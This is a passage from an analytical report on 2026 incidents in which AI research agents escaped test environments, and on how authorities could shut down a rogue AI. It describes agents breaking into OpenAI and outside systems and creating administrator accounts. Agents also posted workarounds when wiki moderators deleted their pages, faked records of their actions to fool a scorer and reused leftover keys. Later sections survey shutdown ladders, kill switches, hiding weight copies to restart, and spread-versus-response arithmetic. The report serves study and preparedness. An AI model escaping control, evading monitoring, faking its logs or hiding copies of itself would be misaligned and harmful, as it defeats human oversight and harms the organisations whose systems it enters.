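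OpenAI responded faster on 19 July, when agents broke further into its own systems. Its monitoring tool raised an alert just after noon GMT, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of an underlying server. One agent finished its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

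The clean-up took longer. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by 23 July they believed they had shut down everything that used this family of research models. On 29 July, nine days after the clean-up began, they found another version still running, even though OpenAI owned the model and controlled the systems it ran on.

### Wikis, government sites and smaller developers

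OpenAI's agents had also been writing to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by the agents on DseWiki, a German site for software developers. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

DseWiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, according to Fortune (2026), but did not know who was behind them. One agent then posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI therefore probably knew about the agents before the researchers published their findings on 4 September. It acknowledged the next day that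 it had not disclosed the incident.

Fortune reported that other researchers soon traced the agents to 12 more websites. Agents made almost 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July to help one another with tasks. They also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times and left somebody's access key in a public log. These actions did little damage, but they went on in public view for weeks before anyone connected them.

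OpenAI then searched its records for more cases. By 1 October it had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still working through about 50 petabytes of data, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The attack on Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four Australian government bodies were among those OpenAI contacted. In one Australian case, which became public in September, an agent hacked a national healthcare database while doing research, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*.

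On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work on its most capable models. The agent had reached very little before the company acted, compared with July.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, though most were presumably much less serious.

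An incident in October shows that an AI system can take data without permission even outside a large laboratory. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how an AI hacking tool called ARTEX got out of a security researcher's test environment and into the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company. The tool downloaded customers' names, phone numbers and email addresses, and parts of their conversations with sales and support staff.

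The first confirmed access was on 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, after the bulk download had finished. The researcher later came forward and said it was an accident and he had deleted the data. He gave WorkOS technical evidence, which the company and an outside investigator checked. If he had stayed silent, WorkOS might have taken much longer to learn where the attack came from. A government watching only the leading developers would not have seen this test.

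### How long the delays were

The table lists the incidents with usable dates. "Noticed" means someone saw suspicious activity, even if they did not yet know an AI was responsible.

| Incident | Began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | An OpenAI team, at about the same time | Little or none |
| Agents take over OpenAI's software store | 26 June | Monitoring tool, 27 June; staff recognise the takeover, 5 July | 1 day for the alert; 9 days for the takeover |
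| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | At most 5 days; 9 days for OpenAI |
| Agents break further into OpenAI's systems | 19 July | Monitoring tool, 19 July | Same day |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | At most about 4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | At most 5 days |
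| ARTEX breaks into WorkOS | 25 October | A WorkOS employee, 30 October | 5 days |

In the OpenAI cases, people or monitoring tools usually noticed something within days, but it took longer to understand what they had noticed. An OpenAI team first saw agents reaching the internet in late May, but the company did not recognise how serious the problem was until 20 July, about eight weeks later. Staff already had the alert and decided that the test could continue, so more monitoring tools would not have solved this.

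That decision was understandable at the time, because the agents were taking part in a hacking test and the staff expected to see hacking. The same difficulty could arise in a takeoff, when a research model would be supposed to write code, run experiments and start other agents. Anyone watching would have to distinguish unauthorised work from a lot of similar work that the company had ordered.

Governments and the public may learn of an incident much later than the company does. Manifold Security, which sells protection against AI agents, has catalogued 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Manifold has a commercial interest in making the problem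 look serious, and a company might warn the authorities privately before it tells the public.

If a rogue AI population doubled every two weeks, it would grow by a little over half in the nine days OpenAI took to link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. During a 70-day delay, it would grow 32-fold. Authorities might still be able to stop it after either delay if it started with a few dozen chips, but they would face a much larger population if they waited for public disclosure than if the company called them immediately.

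The recorded delays may also make detection look faster than it is, because the table cannot include incidents that nobody has noticed. The agents in July made little effort to avoid human attention, sending tens of thousands of messages and overloading a server. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records of the agents' actions, but the fakes they found were small tests. When agents discussed altering their records, they always wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. A system trying to hide from people would probably take longer to catch.

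These delays matter less for a project that people still run. A company would know that it had handed its research over to AI, because it would have made that decision itself. But OpenAI's silence about DseWiki suggests that a company might not tell a government.

### Access without independence

To outlast a blockade, an AI system would need lasting control of hardware that could run its model, not just a few days' use of somebody's computer. It would also need money or willing hosts to keep that hardware running after its developer had turned against it.

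In July the agents had code running on Hugging Face's servers and held credentials for several cloud services. They also sent traffic through a machine belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and from 9 to 13 July they kept files in a stranger's account on another platform. This access let them run small programs and store data. But according to OpenAI, the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's chips, and the attack faded when their runs ended. A system with its own computing power would have carried on.

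Some of what the agents did outlasted their runs. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found digital keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store. Training may also have preserved the behaviour. According to OpenAI, the agents that built a new message board on 8 July came from a model that had trained while agents were using the old one. Rebuilding the software store removed the board but could not change what the model had learned.

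Another agent, ROME, built by researchers linked to Alibaba, reportedly diverted chips to cryptocurrency mining during its training. If the reports are accurate, ROME came closer than any of the agents above to turning computing power into money without permission. But the people training it owned the chips and could switch them off. The proceeds would help a rogue system only if it could keep them and find someone willing to sell it computing power.

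None of these cases shows an AI sustaining itself on resources it obtained. In terms of METR's model of rogue replication, agents have escaped closed environments and got into other people's machines, but they have not paid for hardware, run their own copies on it and replaced the copies they lose. AI can therefore take resources from institutions without their consent for short periods and limited purposes, but nobody has yet shown that it can secure the lasting supply that would defeat a blockade.

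### Unusual tests and incomplete accounts

The conditions in July were unusually favourable to an attack. OpenAI had trained the main model, which it never intended to release, to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The tests gave thousands of copies the same kind of impossible task at the same time, with some safeguards off. OpenAI believes the monitoring on its public products would have detected the attack.

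That claim is only partly reassuring, even if it is true. A takeoff would happen in a company's research department, where unreleased models run under research rules, so the monitoring of public products is the wrong standard. OpenAI has since tightened its network restrictions and increased its monitoring of research. If those changes work, a similar attack would be noticed sooner today than in mid-2026.

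Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from OpenAI. The company chose the period that Wijk and colleagues investigated, agreed the seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their findings. Fortune noted that the review covered only about a week, mainly from 7 to 13 July. The review left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response, which matter most for judging how well the company noticed and reacted.

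The three investigators took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But most of the transcripts seemed to be missing a little of the agent's activity, and some seemed to end early. The investigators also had only six days on site and could not run the main model themselves. To review so much material, they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

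Other disclosures are less detailed. Only 24% of the incidents in Manifold's catalogue came with a full explanation of the cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Without that information, other developers can't easily tell whether their own systems are likely to do the same thing.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 incidents, most of which had not been public before, according to Inc. Russia. The state claims that OpenAI knew of the dangers and did not isolate its experimental systems properly. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the state is singling it out for a problem that every large developer has. The case could force OpenAI to release records that no voluntary review has covered.

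OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models and monitoring systems from the inside, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Outsiders could therefore learn of a problem sooner. But Apollo is allowed to examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. An incident outside the agreed periods would still become known only if OpenAI noticed it and chose to report it, or if somebody like DseWiki's moderators came across the results.

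## Shutting down a system that has spread

A rogue system has no managers to obey a shutdown order, so it stops only if someone, such as the developer, a cloud company, a data centre owner or an electricity supplier, finds the machines it runs on and turns them off. The fifth premise of the blocking argument, that refusal would work, therefore holds for a rogue system only if these people can shut down its copies faster than it makes new ones.

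Switching off a computer works well when people know which one to switch off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts this, but distinguishes stopping one component from stopping the process it belongs to. That process might involve several systems in several organisations, or support an essential service, and other people might already have acted on its results. OpenAI's clean-up in July is a small example, because the administrator accounts its agents had created remained after the agents stopped.

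### Six ways to stop a rogue system

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), a Brown University paper, sets out a six-rung ladder of possible responses. It covers only American authorities and the places where leading American models run. It takes its definition of loss of control from a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The ladder excludes ordinary breakdowns and crimes that people commit with AI, because in both cases officials can find an owner and give them orders.

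| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its access keys | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
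| 4 | Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is itself compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centres | Many companies have to act, and missing one route may be enough |
| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

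Private companies can take the first four steps without waiting for a government. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise measure and does the most damage to everybody else on the site. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents in tests have already shown signs of being able to avoid monitoring, and have used access keys their operators did not know about.

The paper illustrates the ladder with an invented case. A developer licenses a leading model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It demands payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Nobody can cancel all the agent's access keys because nobody has a complete list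 of them. The developer cannot shut the agent down either, because the licence lets the firm run the model on the firm's own hardware.

This scenario does not require superintelligence. The agent's machines are all in one known building, and the difficulty is getting somebody with access to act. Colgan and colleagues describe four reasons why the people on the earlier rungs might fail: the developer might be unwilling to act, it might be unable to act, the system might have turned the developer's own monitoring and access keys against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that control had been lost.

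A capable system could cause these four failures deliberately by deceiving or threatening the people responsible, so according to the paper, all four happening together would not be a run of bad luck. A planner who assumed that the failures were independent, each with a probability of 10%, would expect all four together only once in 10,000 cases and would greatly underestimate the danger.

### Why the power might stay on

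Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best. They found that if federal or state officials decided tomorrow to stop a system by cutting off its electricity, they could not lawfully do it fast enough. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, a shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts.

Electricity may be one of the easiest inputs to withhold. A utility can physically disconnect a customer very quickly, but someone needs the legal authority to order it. Disconnection also may not stop the machines at once, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent cases kept running on backup power. Police could stop a site's generators by blocking diesel deliveries, but the generators would run until the site's tanks are empty.

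The legal obstacles matter most for a moderately dangerous system. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might ignore them in an emergency that threatened the whole country. Congress could also remove them. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act relies on the company to carry out the order, which would not help if the company had lost control of the system.

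The paper assumes that the system cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. It warns that some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

An agent usually consists of a large model and a small program that carries out the model's instructions, and how fast the agent can move depends on which part has to move. The program can run on almost any computer, but the model may stay behind, as OpenAI's models did in July. Officials should then cut the power where the model is running, because the program can do little without the model.

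A leading model is much harder to move. Sending a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, a speed many offices have, but the system also needs a machine with enough advanced chips to run on when it arrives. A court order that takes two days will come too late if the system already has such a machine, but may come soon enough if it still has to find one.

### Matching the response to the incident

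Officials also have to choose the right measure. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and their co-authors, explains that a kill switch can operate at many levels, including the chips, the building, the software and the network. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation technically able to carry out the shutdown, and this may not be the company that built the AI.

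Measures at every level can also be narrow or broad. A network company can block one address or thousands, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Blocking an account might be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that had escaped without its operator's knowledge might require different companies to take several broader measures at once.

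Before issuing an order, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants. The engineers who design those systems know where every valve is, an advantage that an AI regulator would lack.

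*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses by how much infrastructure they would disrupt. The mildest responses would affect at most one data centre. More serious incidents would justify closing whole cloud regions, disrupting networks or disabling robots. In the worst case, a government would shut down power and industrial production over a wide area, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

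He expects a large jump between the mild measures and the serious ones. If a system has spread beyond one data centre, it has probably spread to many, so closing two or three sites may rarely be the right response. A government that had prepared only for single sites might have no suitable option between turning off one building and disrupting a whole region.

Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, many AI systems might interact too fast for people to intervene, as trading programs have done in sudden stock-market crashes. An automatic circuit breaker suits this kind of accident. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. Once the systems stop interacting, the problem usually ends and operators can restart them.

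Because a system that resists control would adapt to an automatic rule, he recommends responding to it with a planned series of increasingly severe steps, each kept in force until people have verified that the threat is over. This approach is slower than an automatic rule and needs approval from senior officials. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the most destructive measures, because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

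### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened the survival of the US government or of humanity. Vermeer considers only measures that might work globally and that the United States could take quickly without other countries' agreement: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that would fight the rogue system.

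A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an **electromagnetic pulse**, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a pulse above 75% of its maximum strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attacker would have to space them out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

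The plan could work only if the United States had enough suitable warheads and missiles, and if the pulse destroyed enough of the electronics the AI relied on. The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire, even though the attack would look like a nuclear first strike.

Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all of this would be true. Only setting off a real pulse would show how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field inside about tenfold, and he suspects that large data centres are also well shielded. The pulse might therefore damage the electricity grid more than the chips. Losing the grid could also stop the AI, but it would do enormous harm to people, who would need power and communications to deal with whatever survived.

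An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the system from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. One method is to make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes by which data reaches their customers. This would cut off most of the internet, but the United States would have to control nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.

The domain name system, which translates website names and other names into numerical addresses, would be easier to attack. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are headquartered in the United States. But stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. People need names much more than software does, so this measure could hinder the response to the AI more than the AI itself.

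Vermeer also considers physically disconnecting the internet. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some of it, and he thinks a complete disconnection is physically impossible in the time available.

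An internet shutdown would work only if the United States gained control of foreign companies almost at once and the AI could not find other routes. It would severely disrupt banking, emergency services and industrial control systems. Even if it succeeded, it would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

Two proposed AI tools would counter the rogue system. One, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue system needed. The other would hunt for and delete copies of the rogue system. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers. The hunter would also have to stay under human control while beating a rogue system that kept adapting.

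Those last two requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep the hunter under control could also make it less effective. But the hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal computing power one machine at a time. The collateral damage would probably be smaller than from a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, unless the owners lost control of the hunter and created a second rogue system. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built one for this purpose and he calls the idea highly speculative.

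He concludes that existing tools may offer no effective answer to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing that situation is essential. This conclusion concerns the most extreme case, an AI that can survive without people to maintain its hardware, which is far beyond anything the incidents of 2026 revealed. He also deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and measures that need advance agreement between countries. Those measures are the most likely to help against a weaker system.

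Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is sceptical of the wider claim that people could not easily shut down malfunctioning AI agents before they caused an existential catastrophe. He argues that this claim needs substantial further assumptions and evidence. The studies of last resorts do not supply that evidence, because they assume from the start that the system has spread. They do not show whether a real system could spread in this way, and none is known to have done so.

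### Removing the copies that remain

Stopping a system's activity does not necessarily remove the system. Gruetzemacher calls stopping it containment and removing it threat neutralisation. If a government contains a rogue system by disconnecting a network, then reconnects the network without removing the system's copies, it faces the same threat again.

A system that expected a shutdown might hide copies of its weights on ordinary people's devices and arrange for them to restart when conditions improved. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that such a copy might run extremely slowly. The system would also need long-term planning and access to many devices. But an inactive copy uses no chips and hardly any electricity, so it would not show the usual signs of a running AI.

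He suggests restarting equipment in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete. A more drastic solution is to keep the networks disconnected indefinitely or replace the computers and network equipment. Replacement would give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts that any government would do it unless the incident had already caused near-existential harm.

Malware provides evidence about how hard it is to clean other people's machines. The worm Conficker began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008 and infected millions of them. Each infected machine regularly checked a changing list of internet addresses for instructions. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which worked out the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them.

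The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day, spread over more than a hundred top-level domains, such as those of individual countries. The group persuaded domain managers around the world to help block these addresses too. It largely kept the creators from using the infected machines, even though most of the bodies involved had no power to command one another.

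Cleaning the machines was much less successful. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten reported in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million computers were still infected six years after the group took over the addresses. National clean-up programmes had made no visible difference. The worm was disappearing more slowly than computers running Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting, so many owners may never have removed it.

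Police had more success at first with Emotet, a program that criminals used to enter computers and install other malware. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its control servers. Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers since the previous April, according to the US Justice Department. Controlling the servers let police send the infected machines an update that deleted Emotet on 25 April, without asking each owner to do anything.

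But Emotet returned in November 2021, when criminals used another network of infected computers to spread it. By March 2022, the security company Lumen had found about 130,000 newly infected machines. The police had removed most of the running copies without catching everyone who could rebuild the network. Similarly, authorities could delete every running copy of an AI but miss a stored file of its weights, which a person or another system could use to restart it.

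In both cases, the defenders exploited the malware's need for instructions from a central source. The remaining copies of Conficker sat idle and did little harm once its creators could not reach them. A rogue AI might not need such instructions, because each copy could make its own plans. Blocking its communications would still prevent the copies from coordinating, but they could keep acting on their own, and a single remaining copy of a capable AI might start the whole process again.

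In other ways, an AI would be easier to remove than Conficker, which could live unnoticed for years on a neglected home computer. A leading model needs expensive chips that run hot and use a lot of power, and the chips' owners would usually want them back. This advantage shrinks if smaller models become dangerous. Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown relatively straightforward while an AI is confined to data centres, but think it is unclear whether anyone could stop one that had spread widely across personal computers.

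### How delay changes the odds

Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on machines that people can identify and has not yet built up spare copies. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this opportunity could close. Suppose the system starts at one site and the number of sites doubles every three days. When the authorities respond, they try to shut down every site at once, and each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success. The probability that they remove all *n* sites is

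0.9^*n*.

If the authorities respond after 9 days, they face 8 sites and have a 43% chance of shutting down all of them. If they respond after 18 days, they face 64 sites and the chance falls to 0.12%, even though they are just as likely to succeed at each site. OpenAI took 9 days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the response at 18 days.

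| Assumption | Sites after 18 days | Chance of removing them all |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 64 | 0.12% |
| Each removal has a 99% chance of success | 64 | 53% |
| Sites double every 6 days | 8 | 43% |
| Only 16 sites have suitable hardware | 16 | 19% |

Halving the speed of the spread helps exactly as much as halving the response time. A limit on suitable hardware also helps the authorities, because the system stops growing once it has used every site it can reach. With a limit of 16 sites, it would stop after 12 days, and further delay would not lower the odds of success. Knowing where those 16 sites were would help the authorities even more, because they could inspect them all, which would raise the chance of success at each one.

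The real limit might be much higher. A CBS News report on electricity use by data centres describes a Harvard study of 403 very large American ones and adds that more than twice as many now operate. At the speed in the example, a system would need about 29 days to reach 800 sites, so that limit would not help a government that responded after 18 days. Smaller sites could also host the system, since a leading open model needs so few chips. But a site with enough hardware would be available only if its owner rented it to the system or left it badly defended.

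Assuming that sites are independent and equally difficult to remove can make the estimated chance of success too low or too high. If the shutdown method either works everywhere or fails everywhere, and has a 90% chance of working, the authorities have a 90% chance of complete success however many sites there are. But if seven of the eight sites on day 9 have a 90% chance of removal and the eighth, perhaps in an uncooperative country, has a 10% chance, the probability of removing them all falls from 43% to about 5%.

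Judging a shutdown by a single attempt is also too harsh, because the authorities could try again. After the failed response on day 18, an average of 6.4 sites would remain, and the system would need about ten days to get back to 64. If the authorities repeated the operation every week with the same success rate, each round would leave about half as many sites as the one before. After five rounds, an average of 0.4 sites would remain, so the chance that none remained would be at least 59%.

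Weekly operations would stop working if the chance of removing each site fell below about 80%, because the system would then replace its losses before the next round. That could happen if the authorities removed the easy sites first and the system used its remaining sites to learn from the attack. Officials also seem unlikely to carry out one of the broader shutdowns every week, so repeated operations would have to rely on narrow measures that the public could tolerate. Even a campaign that eventually succeeded might come too late if the system could do its worst damage in the first month.

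### Preparations that improve the odds

Some preparations would slow the spread of a rogue AI even before the authorities had found any copies. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, online financial services and freelance job sites should check their customers' identities, since a rogue AI might use all three. Companies could have friendly hackers look for security flaws. Governments could also run publicity campaigns telling people not to cooperate with rogue AIs, although people earning good money from one might ignore the advice.

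Gruetzemacher recommends secure food and medicine supplies and spare capacity in the electricity system, so that an emergency shutdown would hurt fewer people. Leaders would then be more willing to order one. He considers these preparations politically easier than slowing AI development, and many of them would also be useful in a war or a natural disaster. But voters may prefer to spend the money on something else, and no amount of preparation would make a long, widespread blackout harmless.

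He also recommends physical controls that let people shut down energy infrastructure quickly. An AI could persuade an operator not to use such a control, but could not disable it by breaking into software. A circuit breaker that fails should disconnect the equipment it protects. Data centre customers normally want the opposite, so operators would probably have to accept more false shutdowns.

Gruetzemacher hopes that good preparation would deter a system from attempting a takeover by making success less likely. But in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that deterrence would work on a powerful rogue AI, because threats of sanctions, prosecution or even force may mean little to it. Their objection is strongest against threats of punishment. A system that cared only about its goal could still have a reason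 not to start an attempt that was likely to fail, unless it expected to be replaced soon anyway.

Generous and colleagues want governments to create dedicated response teams and put equipment in place before an AI escapes. This seems a sensible place to start, because the officials and analysts in RAND's exercises had no list of what to unplug first. But Generous and colleagues also warn that developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and counter it, and compare this to giving an enemy one's war plans. Governments would therefore have to keep some details secret while telling hundreds of cloud companies, utilities and foreign partners enough to act together within hours.
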